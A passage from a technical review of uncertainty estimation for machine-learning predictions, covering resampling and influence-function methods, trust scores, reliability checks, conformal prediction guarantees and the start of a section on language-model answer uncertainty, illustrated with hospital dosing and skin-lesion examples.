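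Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), replaces each retraining with a single step from the trained weights, ŵ:

1. For each training example i, compute g_i, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. Also compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and count how often each example appears in it. Call the counts c_1 to c_n.
3. Estimate the weights that retraining would have produced:

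w* ≈ ŵ − H⁻¹ Σ_i (c_i − 1) g_i

4. Run x* through the network with the weights w*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The standard deviation of the predictions is the uncertainty score.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the dose it predicts for everyone, and the training doses are 18, 20 and 25 mg. With half the squared error as the loss, training gives the mean, 21 mg. The gradients are 3, 1 and −4, and H is 3. A bootstrap sample with 18 twice and 25 once has counts of 2, 0 and 1, so the estimated weight is 21 − (3 − 1)/3, or 20.33 mg. Retraining on 18, 18 and 25 gives exactly the same answer because this loss is a parabola, whereas a network's loss resembles one only close to the trained weights.

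For a large training set, the square of the score is approximately

σ²(x*) ≈ Σ_i r_i² (J(x*) H⁻¹ J(x_i)ᵀ)²

where r_i is the network's error on example i and J(x) holds the derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights. The squared bracket measures how similar x* and x_i are from the network's point of view, which can differ a great deal from how close their raw values are. The score is therefore high when the network made large errors on the training examples that it handles in the same way as x*. The linearised Laplace approximation uses the similar expression J(x*) H⁻¹ J(x*)ᵀ, which doesn't include the errors.

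The score is uninformative if a network fits every training example exactly, because every r_i is then zero and so is the score at every input, even one unlike any training example. Large networks often come close to an exact fit.

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight small regression problems, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. They first checked how well RUE identified predictions with an error above a given tolerance. For most datasets and tolerances, RUE had a higher AUROC than the Laplace approximation, a density estimate based on the raw inputs, and a simpler bootstrap that takes one small gradient step per sample and doesn't use H. But on the power plant data, every method's AUROC was below 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

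They then turned the scores into predictive distributions by adding a noise variance estimated from the training errors. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | RUE | Laplace | Simple bootstrap | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 2.54 | 4.12 | 2.55 | 2.46 | 2.39 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.27 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.99 | 1.40 |
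| Robot arm | −0.34 | 0.11 | −0.32 | −0.95 | −1.19 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 4.51 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Wine quality | 1.01 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.99 | 1.55 | 1.18 |

On the yacht data, the deep ensemble gave the true values about six times the probability density that RUE did. The comparison is rough, because the figures for dropout and ensembles come from an earlier paper and Schulam and Saria didn't tune their networks for each dataset. A bigger problem for RUE is that the simple bootstrap did almost as well without H, the part of RUE that takes the most computation.

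RUE needs the weights, the loss function and the training data, or at least the gradients. A network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units has 751 weights, so H has about 564,000 entries, which is manageable. For larger networks, Schulam and Saria suggest approximations to H but leave testing them to future work.

### Influence functions and the jackknife

RUE changes the counts of all the training examples at once. Changing only one of them gives an influence function, an older tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used to trace a network's predictions back to its training data. The influence of a training example z on the loss at x* is

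I(z, x*) = −∇L(x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, a positive value means that giving z more weight would increase the loss at x*, so z is harmful to that prediction. A negative value means that z is helpful. The loss at x* depends on the true label, which the hospital doesn't have for a new patient, so an audit has to look at the change in the prediction instead.

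The jackknife does this by leaving out one training example at a time. In its simplest form, it retrains the model without example i, records the error r_i on that example, and uses a high percentile of these errors as the margin around every prediction. A margin of 2 mg would therefore apply to both a young child and a forty-year-old, even if the training data include no one near 40.

In *Discriminative Jackknife*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) let the margin vary with the input. They also calculate f_−i(x*), the prediction at x* without example i, and set the ends of the interval at percentiles of f_−i(x*) − r_i and f_−i(x*) + r_i. The interval widens where the prediction depends heavily on individual examples. They use influence functions with a second-order correction instead of retraining the network n times. The computation still grows with both the number of examples and the number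 of weights, which they name as the method's key limitation.

### What the Hessian approximation misses

For modern networks, influence functions predict the effects of retraining poorly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reviews the evidence and identifies two major causes. The formula assumes that training reached an optimum, which it often hasn't, and that retraining would start from the current weights. Real retraining starts from new random weights and may end in a different mode. RUE has the same limitation, since all its estimated networks lie near the original one.

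*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that the matrix H was typically singular or nearly so, even in small networks, so it had no usable inverse. Software for large networks also simplifies H in several stages, for example by ignoring the links between layers, and each stage adds error. Schulam and Saria made H invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, large enough to bring its smallest eigenvalue to at least 1. This change can hide some of the uncertainty. If no training example depends on a certain combination of weights, every g_i is zero in that direction, so RUE never varies it, even though the prediction for a forty-year-old may depend on it. The Laplace approximation, by contrast, lets the weights vary most in such directions.

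Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample weights around the trained solution and measure how the losses on different examples vary together, which avoids inverting H. They report that the method scales to networks with billions of weights. However, they aim to explain predictions, and whether the method is useful as an uncertainty score is still an open question.

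Even a perfect approximation of the bootstrap might be disappointing. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) notes that each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the training examples and cites earlier evidence that ensembles trained on such samples perform worse than other approaches.

### The trust score

The trust score doesn't need the weights at all. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the classifier's answer with the labelled examples closest to x*. They first remove the most isolated examples of each class, which may be outliers or labelling errors. The score is then

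trust score = (distance from x* to the nearest other class) / (distance from x* to the predicted class)

Suppose the nearest benign lesion is at distance 2 from a new photograph, and the nearest malignant one is at distance 6. If the network predicts "benign", the trust score is 6/2 = 3. If it predicts "malignant", the score is 2/6, or about 0.33, and someone should review the prediction.

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how far the input is from either class. A carpet at distances of 200 and 600 from the two classes would also score 3.

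Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about how the classes are arranged, a high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier at x*, and a low score means it disagrees. Even the best possible classifier makes errors on ambiguous lesions, so a prediction with a high score can still be wrong.

On five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or logistic regression. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement, and the researchers call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. Using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels didn't solve the problem.

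A possible reason is that one term in the theory's error bound shrinks like n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of dimensions. Halving this term takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions, but about a trillion times as much in 20. The relevant D can be much smaller than the number of pixels if the images vary in only a few ways, but even then the distances may not reflect what matters for the diagnosis.

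### Density and local fit

The carpet example shows why an audit needs to check two things separately. The density principle requires x* to resemble the training data, and the local-fit principle requires the model to have been accurate on the training examples most similar to x*. The carpet violates the density principle, whereas a lesion of a common type that the classifier often gets wrong satisfies it but violates the local-fit principle. Schulam and Saria trace both ideas to a 1992 paper by Leonard and colleagues and argue that RUE combines them in one score.

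Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) apply the two tests in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*. Their density test counts how many of the patient's attributes fall outside borders derived from the training data. Their local fit test measures the classifier's accuracy on the k nearest training examples. They treat a prediction as reliable if it passes both.

They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict deaths in intensive care. All the training patients were men, while 72% of the test patients were women. The method classified 45% of the test predictions as reliable, and all of those were correct. But it classified about 44% of the predictions for women as reliable, compared with 47% for men, so it seems to have avoided errors without detecting much of the shift from men to women.

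Nicora and colleagues acknowledge that checking one attribute at a time misses unusual combinations. For example, the training data may include many four-year-olds and many people who weigh 80 kg, but a four-year-old who weighs 80 kg would still be unusual. More elaborate measures of density don't always help. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) found that alternative measures were no better at identifying unreliable weather predictions.

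The local-fit test can mislead if the model has memorised its training data, because the model will then look accurate everywhere. Running the test on separate validation examples avoids this problem, and Nicora and colleagues allow this.

### RelAI and the multiple sclerosis study

Both tests require training data at the hospital that uses the model, which may breach patients' privacy. *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) describes how RelAI, a software package from the same research group, replaces the data with two additional models.

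To check density, RelAI trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction should be accurate for inputs like the training data and poor for others, so RelAI rejects x* if the mean squared difference between input and reconstruction exceeds a threshold. To check local fit, it creates artificial patients by adding random noise to the training examples. It labels each one "reliable" if the classifier is accurate enough on the k nearest real examples, and trains a second classifier, the proxy, to predict these labels. The hospital then needs only the autoencoder and the proxy.

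In a simulation with two input variables, RelAI rejected 938 of 1,200 points from a shifted cluster. The classifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two classes) was 0.856 on the predictions RelAI accepted and 0.682 on those it rejected. The gap was smaller for a method based on the classifier's own uncertainty, with 0.769 on accepted predictions and 0.710 on rejected ones.

The group then tried to predict which patients with multiple sclerosis would get worse, again with a random forest. They trained it on 193 patients who had received their diagnosis within 500 days. Of the 202 test patients, 165 had waited longer. The researchers removed the delay in diagnosis from the inputs to test whether the autoencoder could detect the difference from the other variables alone. This part of the study tested only the density principle.

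RelAI accepted 62 predictions and rejected 140. The classifier did poorly on the whole test set but considerably better on the accepted cases. The median delay was about 870 days among accepted patients and 1,476 among rejected ones, with a p-value of 0.038. Peracchio and colleagues take this to show that the method can detect such a shift, but the evidence is weak. They compared eleven characteristics, so one p-value just below 0.05 isn't surprising. Their reported quartiles also imply that about three quarters of the accepted patients had waited more than 500 days, and that RelAI rejected at least 21 of the 37 patients who had waited 500 days or less.

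Where patients lived made a larger difference. RelAI accepted the predictions for 50 of the 108 patients from towns, but only 12 of the 94 from cities and rural areas. It rejected the predictions for all five patients who weren't white. These groups may have been rare in the training data, but a hospital that ignored rejected predictions would help them less. The journal version, *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), also reports an association with residence, along with sex and eye symptoms, neither of which was statistically significant in the earlier version.

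RelAI's additional models can repeat the original model's mistakes. If the training labels contain a systematic error, a classifier that has learned it will look accurate, and the proxy will learn to classify its predictions as reliable. The autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, because its training doesn't prevent this, and a plain carpet might be quite easy to reconstruct. The results also depend on thresholds the user must choose. *End-User Confidence in Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictions Applied to Biomedical Data* (Peracchio and Nicora, 2025) presents a faster approach that takes less than 0.2 milliseconds per case and agrees closely with previous methods, but it could reproduce their errors.

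### Plug-in modules

If the seller gives access to the network's hidden layers, the hospital can attach a small network module without changing the original weights. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) uses one such module to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The module takes the features m from a chosen layer and produces two outputs.

The first is a variance, which serves as the aleatoric estimate. The module learns it from labelled data, much as a regression network learns to predict its own noise. The second is an altered set of features, m′. During training, the module tries to make m′ as different from m as possible without changing the network's prediction. At x*, the epistemic estimate is the amount by which the prediction changes after all:

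U(x*) = ‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁

where F is the rest of the network and the double bars add up the absolute differences. The idea is that the module has learned which changes are harmless for familiar inputs, and that these changes are less likely to be harmless for unfamiliar ones.

Xu and Fan tested the module on networks trained to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye and to classify skin lesions. The first two rows of the table show the AUROC for detecting misclassified images. The remaining rows show how well the glaucoma network's scores separated its usual images from unfamiliar ones.

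| Task | CUPID, aleatoric | CUPID, epistemic | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on glaucoma images | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| Errors on skin lesions | 0.769 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| Eye images from PAPILA | 0.379 | 0.877 | 0.733 |
| Eye images from ACRIMA | 0.717 | 0.978 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.983 | 0.898 | 0.887 |

In every row, one of CUPID's two scores was the best, but which one varied. The aleatoric score's AUROC of 0.379 on PAPILA means that it was usually lower for these unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Yet it was better than the epistemic score at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, which are even less familiar to a glaucoma network. Xu and Fan attribute the differences to the kind of uncertainty that dominates each dataset. They may be right, but a hospital would need to know in advance which score to use. The choice of layer also matters, since moving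 the module to an earlier layer raised the epistemic AUROC for detecting errors on skin lesions from 0.855 to 0.901 but lowered the aleatoric AUROC.

The explanation for the epistemic score is also open to doubt, because most of the performance doesn't depend on the search for large harmless changes. When Xu and Fan stopped rewarding the module for making m′ different from m, the AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.839 on PAPILA and only from 0.978 to 0.977 on ACRIMA.

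Other modules need different kinds of access. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) rescales and shifts the scores that enter softmax for each input to obtain the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This needs the least access to the network's interior, but labels still don't show how much evidence the network should report. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network's activation functions with Gaussian processes whose means match the original functions. The predictions stay the same, and a single forward pass also gives a variance, but the method needs stored activations from the training data. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also uses activation patterns, and reports more meaningful scores than Monte Carlo dropout on regression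 problems.

All these modules are vulnerable to feature collapse in the layers before them. An autoencoder that works from the raw image doesn't depend on those layers.

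## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

None of the scores described so far comes with a guarantee. If an ensemble gives a photograph an uncertainty of 0.3, the hospital doesn't know how often such predictions are wrong. Conformal prediction turns such a score into a prediction set, a set or interval of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. It needs only the network's outputs and some labelled examples, so it also works on a classifier the hospital has bought. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and researchers have since extended it to many kinds of output, including generated text.

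### Split conformal prediction

Most users choose the split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Hold out n labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. These are the calibration data.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger the worse the answer y fits the input x. For a dose, this could be the size of the error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the network's prediction.
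3. Compute the score of each calibration example, using its true answer.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, q. For a target coverage of 1 − α, k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For the new input x*, return every answer y with s(x*, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration patients and wants 90% coverage. Then k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 2.5 mg and the network recommends 20 mg for a new patient, her interval runs from 17.5 to 22.5 mg.

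For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the network gives the class. With a cut-off of 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the set contains the first two.

### Why the guarantee holds

The calibration scores are S_1 to S_99, and S_100 is the new patient's score, computed with her true dose. S_100 is not yet known, but the interval contains her true dose exactly when S_100 is at most q. Since q is the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores, this happens exactly when S_100 is among the 90 smallest of all 100. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that its rank is 90 or lower is 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

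By the same argument, coverage is at least 1 − α for any n and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The extra 1 in the formula for k accounts for the new patient. With 100 calibration patients, k is 91, and using the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. With fewer than nine calibration patients, k is larger than n, so the interval has to be infinite.

The proof makes no assumption about the network, so even a useless one would reach 90% coverage, though with very wide intervals. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement. Exchangeability fails if the hospital calibrates on the training data, because the network's errors there tend to be smaller than on new patients.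 The guarantee also fails if the hospital compares two networks on the calibration data and keeps the better one.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital calibrates only once, so the coverage for its later patients depends on which calibration patients it happened to draw. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the patients are independent draws and there are no ties, coverage with 99 calibration patients follows a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points.

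Some related methods lack this stability. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, and retrains the model for every candidate answer. The jackknife+ builds its intervals from leave-one-out predictions, as do the intervals that Alaa and van der Schaar approximated. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that, for each method, some training algorithms produce intervals that almost never contain the truth on roughly 10% of large training sets. This rules out a general guarantee, but those algorithms are contrived, so the result doesn't show that such failures are common.

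### What the average hides

Suppose that 80% of the hospital's patients have common histories and their intervals contain the true dose 97.5% of the time. The other 20% have unusual histories, and their intervals contain it only 60% of the time. The marginal coverage is

0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90

This is exactly the target, but the interval for a patient with an unusual history has a 40% chance of missing the true value. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's intervals have 95% coverage overall but are wrong for every patient under 25. This can happen if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

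Classification has the same problem. If 90% of lesions are benign, a method that always returns the set {benign} has 90% coverage and misses every malignant lesion.

Marginal coverage does put some limit on how bad things can get. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, points out that for any fraction δ, at least 1 − δ of inputs must have a coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With a 90% target and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of patients have a coverage of 50% or more. With δ = 0.1, the bound on coverage is zero. A tighter version uses the variance V of the coverage across inputs, and replaces 1 − α/δ with

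1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ)

In the example above, V is 0.0225, and the bound for 80% of patients rises from 50% to 60%. But V is unknown in practice, and a patient cannot tell from such a bound whether she is among the 80%.

### Why coverage at every input is impossible

Conditional coverage means 90% coverage at each patient's own x*. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee it for every distribution of the data when the inputs are continuous, meaning that each exact input has zero probability.

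In Angelopoulos and colleagues' version, a method with such a guarantee must include every answer y in its set at every input x with a probability of at least 90%. The interval for a dose must therefore be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. The hospital could do as well without any data by choosing at random, returning every possible dose with 90% probability and an empty set otherwise.

The proof relies on the fact that the data can't rule out any outcome at an unseen input. Let P be the true distribution, x an exact input that no patient has under P, and 5,000 mg an absurd dose. Let P′ be the same as P, except that a tiny fraction ε of patients have input x and need 5,000 mg. Under P′, then, every patient with input x needs 5,000 mg. The guarantee has to hold for P′ too, so under P′ the set at x must include 5,000 mg with a probability of at least 90%.

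But the method uses only its n examples, and the chance that these include any of the added patients is at most nε. With 1,000 examples and ε at one in a million, that chance is at most 0.1%. The data are therefore almost always the same under both distributions, so the method must also include 5,000 mg with a probability of at least 89.9% under P. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, this lower bound rises to 90%.

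The conclusion applies to every continuous distribution, even the simplest, because the data can't establish that the distribution is simple. Photographs aren't strictly continuous, since their pixels have a finite number of possible values, but the argument works almost as well whenever the same input is very unlikely to appear twice. It doesn't apply if the input takes only a few values, each of which appears many times in the data. Under the assumption that similar patients need similar doses, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

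Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 1% divided by a tenth, or 10%. They proved that essentially no method can produce shorter intervals on average while keeping this guarantee. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99% intervals are about 57% wider than 90% intervals.

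The weaker guarantee is so hard to obtain because it must hold for every group of patients, however unusual. When no two patients share an input, the patients whose doses turned out to be surprising form a group that can be identified from inputs alone, so the method must cover those doses too. Guarantees for ordinary groups, such as age bands, are much easier to obtain.

### Intervals of different widths

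With |y − f(x)| as the score, every patient gets an interval of the same width. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mg for half the patients and 3 mg for the other half. Even with unlimited data, the cut-off for 90% coverage overall is about 3.85 mg, which covers nearly all of the first half but only about 80% of the second. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) illustrates similar coverage gaps that persist however much data is available, including one caused by fitting a straight line to a curve.

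A simple improvement is to divide each error by σ(x), an estimate of the likely size of the error at x. The interval is then f(x*) ± qσ(x*). σ(x) could be any of the earlier uncertainty estimates for regression, such as the standard deviation of an ensemble. Conformal prediction then corrects the overall scale of the estimate, much as temperature scaling corrects a classifier's average confidence.

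Conformalized quantile regression, or CQR, doesn't require the interval to be symmetric. Romano and colleagues introduced it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). For 90% coverage, the developer trains a model to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of the dose at each input, l(x) and u(x). The score is the signed distance from the true dose to this range:

s(x, y) = max(l(x) − y, y − u(x))

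The score is positive when the true value is outside the predicted range and negative when it is inside. The final interval is [l(x*) − q, u(x*) + q], so calibration widens the range if it was too narrow on average and shrinks it if it was too wide. For example, if q is 0.5 mg, a predicted range of 4 to 6 mg for a young child becomes 3.5 to 6.5 mg, and a range of 18 to 26 mg for an older patient becomes 17.5 to 26.5 mg.

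CQR keeps the marginal guarantee, but its coverage at x* depends on how accurate the predicted percentiles are there. If the training data include nobody near age 40 and the model predicts a range that is 5 mg too narrow for a forty-year-old, CQR still adds only the 0.5 mg on each side that it adds for everyone else.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

If the hospital knows which groups matter, it can use Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates a separate cut-off for each group and guarantees at least 90% coverage within each. The groups can also depend on the true label. To decide whether "malignant" belongs in the set, the hospital compares its score with those of the malignant calibration examples only. For "benign", it uses only the benign examples. At least 90% of malignant lesions then have "malignant" in their sets, which rules out the method that always returns {benign}.

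Each group needs at least nine calibration examples of its own to get a finite interval at a 90% target, so dividing 1,000 patients into 200 groups of five would give everyone an infinite interval. The groups also can't overlap, so "under 25" and "diabetic" can't be two of the groups, because a patient may be both.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove the restriction on overlap. They start from the fact that a prediction set C has exactly 90% coverage at (almost) every input if and only if

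E[f(X) (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − 0.9)] = 0

for every function f, where 1{…} is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. The function f acts as a weight on patients. If it is 1 for everybody, the equation describes marginal coverage. If it is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for the rest, it describes coverage among patients under 25. Nobody can satisfy the equation for every f, but it is possible to do so for a limited family.

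To do this, the method replaces the single cut-off with a function g(x) from the same family and fits g with the pinball loss, which for a score S is 0.9(S − g) if S is above g and 0.1(g − S) if it is below. This loss penalizes a g that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best constant g has about nine tenths of the scores below it. For each candidate answer, the method adds the new patient's score to the calibration data, refits g, and keeps the answer if its score is no higher than g(x*). An earlier method left the new patient out of the fit, and in simulations its coverage was noticeably too low when there were only 10 or 20 calibration examples for each coefficient in g.

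With a finite list of groups, coverage is at least 90% in each group. If the scores are continuous, it exceeds 90% by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share of patients. For 20 overlapping groups, 9,999 calibration patients and a group with a tenth of the patients, the excess is at most 2 percentage points. If the family of functions is too flexible, g can pass through every score and the prediction set contains every answer. Gibbs and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on complicated functions. With the penalty, exact coverage is no longer possible, but the method can estimate how far the coverage will be from the target for a given f.

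### When the patients change

The marginal guarantee fails if the new patients come from a different population. In the earlier example, suppose the hospital opens a clinic where 60% of patients have unusual histories instead of 20%. Even if nothing else changes, coverage falls to 0.4 × 0.975 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 75%.

This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and answer doesn't. If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) to weight each calibration example by how much more common its input is in the new population than in the old one, and to take a weighted percentile of the scores. The new patient also receives a weight, and if it is more than 10% of the total, a 90% interval is infinite. An infinite interval is appropriate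 for someone quite unlike the calibration patients, but the result depends on whether the hospital estimated the weights correctly.

The method of Gibbs and colleagues handles a family of shifts at once, because weighting patients by f is the same as changing the mix of patients. The user must choose the family in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that this requires precise knowledge of which shifts to expect and that the prediction sets may be larger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows families in which the labels shift along with the inputs.

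Gibbs and Candès proposed an online method for arbitrary and unknown shifts in 2021. It widens the prediction sets after a miss and narrows them after a success. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this guarantees coverage only on average over the stream of data. A method could meet a 90% target by returning every possible answer for nine of every ten patients and an empty set for the tenth. The online method also needs the true answers soon after each prediction, which a hospital waiting years for an outcome can't provide.

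### Coverage close to x*

The hospital can also weight its calibration patients as if there were a covariate shift, with all new patients coming from a small region around x*. The calibration patients closest to x* then get the most weight. Guan's localized conformal prediction uses weights of this kind. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) contrasts it with CQR, which adapts the score rather than the cut-off.

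Tibshirani and colleagues show that suitable weights on the calibration patients guarantee 90% coverage for a patient drawn at random from around a chosen centre. As the region shrinks, this gets closer to conditional coverage, but fewer calibration patients have much weight and the intervals become less informative. Another limitation is that the guarantee is for a random neighbour of the centre rather than the actual patient, who is at the centre. Hore and Barber therefore move the centre a random distance away from x*. Their guarantee then depends on the shifted point, which makes it hard to explain to the patient.

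Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the input, α(x), and limit its size as a whole:

(E[α(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ 0.1

With k = 1, the condition is marginal coverage. As k grows, it approaches the impossible requirement that the miss rate be at most 10% everywhere. The example with common and unusual histories meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where the left-hand side is about 0.18.

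Estimating the square of α(x) directly would take two patients with exactly the same x, and continuous data contain only one. Lee and Ren replace α(x) with the average miss rate in a neighbourhood around a randomly chosen point. They assign two calibration patients to each neighbourhood and estimate the square of this average from how often the intervals miss both. For k = 2, at most (0.1/0.2)², or a quarter, of the neighbourhoods have an average miss rate of 20% or more, compared with at most half for k = 1. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the distribution, but a patient's own miss rate can still be higher than the average around her.

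It is hard to tell how much these adaptations help in practice. Colombo compared four methods on data on aircraft wing noise, with a 95% coverage target. The last column is an estimate of V, the variance of coverage across inputs, which would be zero if conditional coverage were perfect.

| Method | Marginal coverage | Average width | Estimated V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 95.1% | 14.2 | 0.013 |
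| Error divided by σ(x) | 95.3% | 14.3 | 0.012 |
| CQR | 94.7% | 21.0 | 0.015 |
| Local weights | 94.1% | 13.3 | 0.013 |

The differences in V are smaller than its variation between random splits of the data. The estimate also comes from the hits and misses of only a few neighbours. With five neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095, so the table can't show whether any method has nearly even coverage.

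### Reading the size of a set

If a method gives every input an interval of the same width, that width carries no information about x*, and a large width only means that the network makes large errors in general. When the width varies, it reflects the model's own estimate of how hard the input is, with a correction to the scale. Width also depends on the method. In the table, CQR's intervals were about 50% wider than the constant-width ones at nearly the same coverage. A wide interval is therefore a reason for caution mainly if it is wide compared with other patients' intervals from the same method. Even then, the width doesn't show whether the cause is noise in the data or a lack of similar examples.

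A small prediction set can be wrong more often than the overall coverage suggests. Suppose a classifier returns both "benign" and "malignant" for 500 of 1,000 patients and a single label for the rest, with 90% coverage overall. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all 100 misses are among the 500 single labels. A hospital that acted on those single labels without further checks would be wrong 20% of the time, twice the rate it might expect from the 90% target.

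With a more accurate classifier, the most doubtful cases can get the smallest sets. The hospital's lesion classifier is right 92% of the time, so the true class has a probability above 0.5 for more than 90% of lesions, and the cut-off for 90% coverage is likely to be below 0.5. If it is, no photograph can get both labels. With a cut-off of 0.3, for example, a class needs a probability of at least 0.7 to enter the set. An ambiguous lesion with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then gets an empty set, while a photograph of a carpet gets the single label "benign" if the network gives that class a probability of 0.95.

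## Uncertainty of a language model's answer to one prompt

Software can build a prediction set for a classifier by checking every class in turn. A language model answers in free text, so there is no complete list of answers to check, and many of the possible answers mean the same thing. Gillis and Trappenberg describe research on uncertainty in these models as fast-growing and still largely heuristic.

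Suppose a doctor asks a language model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. The model may answer correctly on one run and give "KRAS G12D", a different mutant, on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations, meaning false answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

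Four kinds of signal can help the doctor judge the answer:

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Extra work for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each piece of the answer | An average probability or an entropy | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same prompt | The share that agree, or an entropy over meanings | About ten answers, plus comparisons |
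| Stated confidence | A request for a confidence score | A number or phrase that the model writes | A few more words of output |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | An estimated chance of being right, or an estimated entropy | Almost none, after training the probe |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer, s, with tokens s_1 to s_N, is the product

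P(s | x*) = P(s_1 | x*) × P(s_2 | x*, s_1) × … × P(s_N | x*, s_1, …, s_(N−1))

where x* is the prompt. Longer answers get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both answers the same score. Farquhar and colleagues say that this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

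Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose 19 tokens of the doctor's answer have a probability of 0.99, and the token that distinguishes G12C from G12D has a probability of 0.5. The average corresponds to a probability of 0.96 per token, although the medical content has a probability of only 0.5.

The choice of wording can make a model seem less certain than it is. A model may give "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" a low probability only because it could have stated the same fact in many other ways. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that, before correcting for meaning, the entropy of a model's words had a correlation of about zero with the uncertainty it was meant to reflect.

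### Semantic entropy

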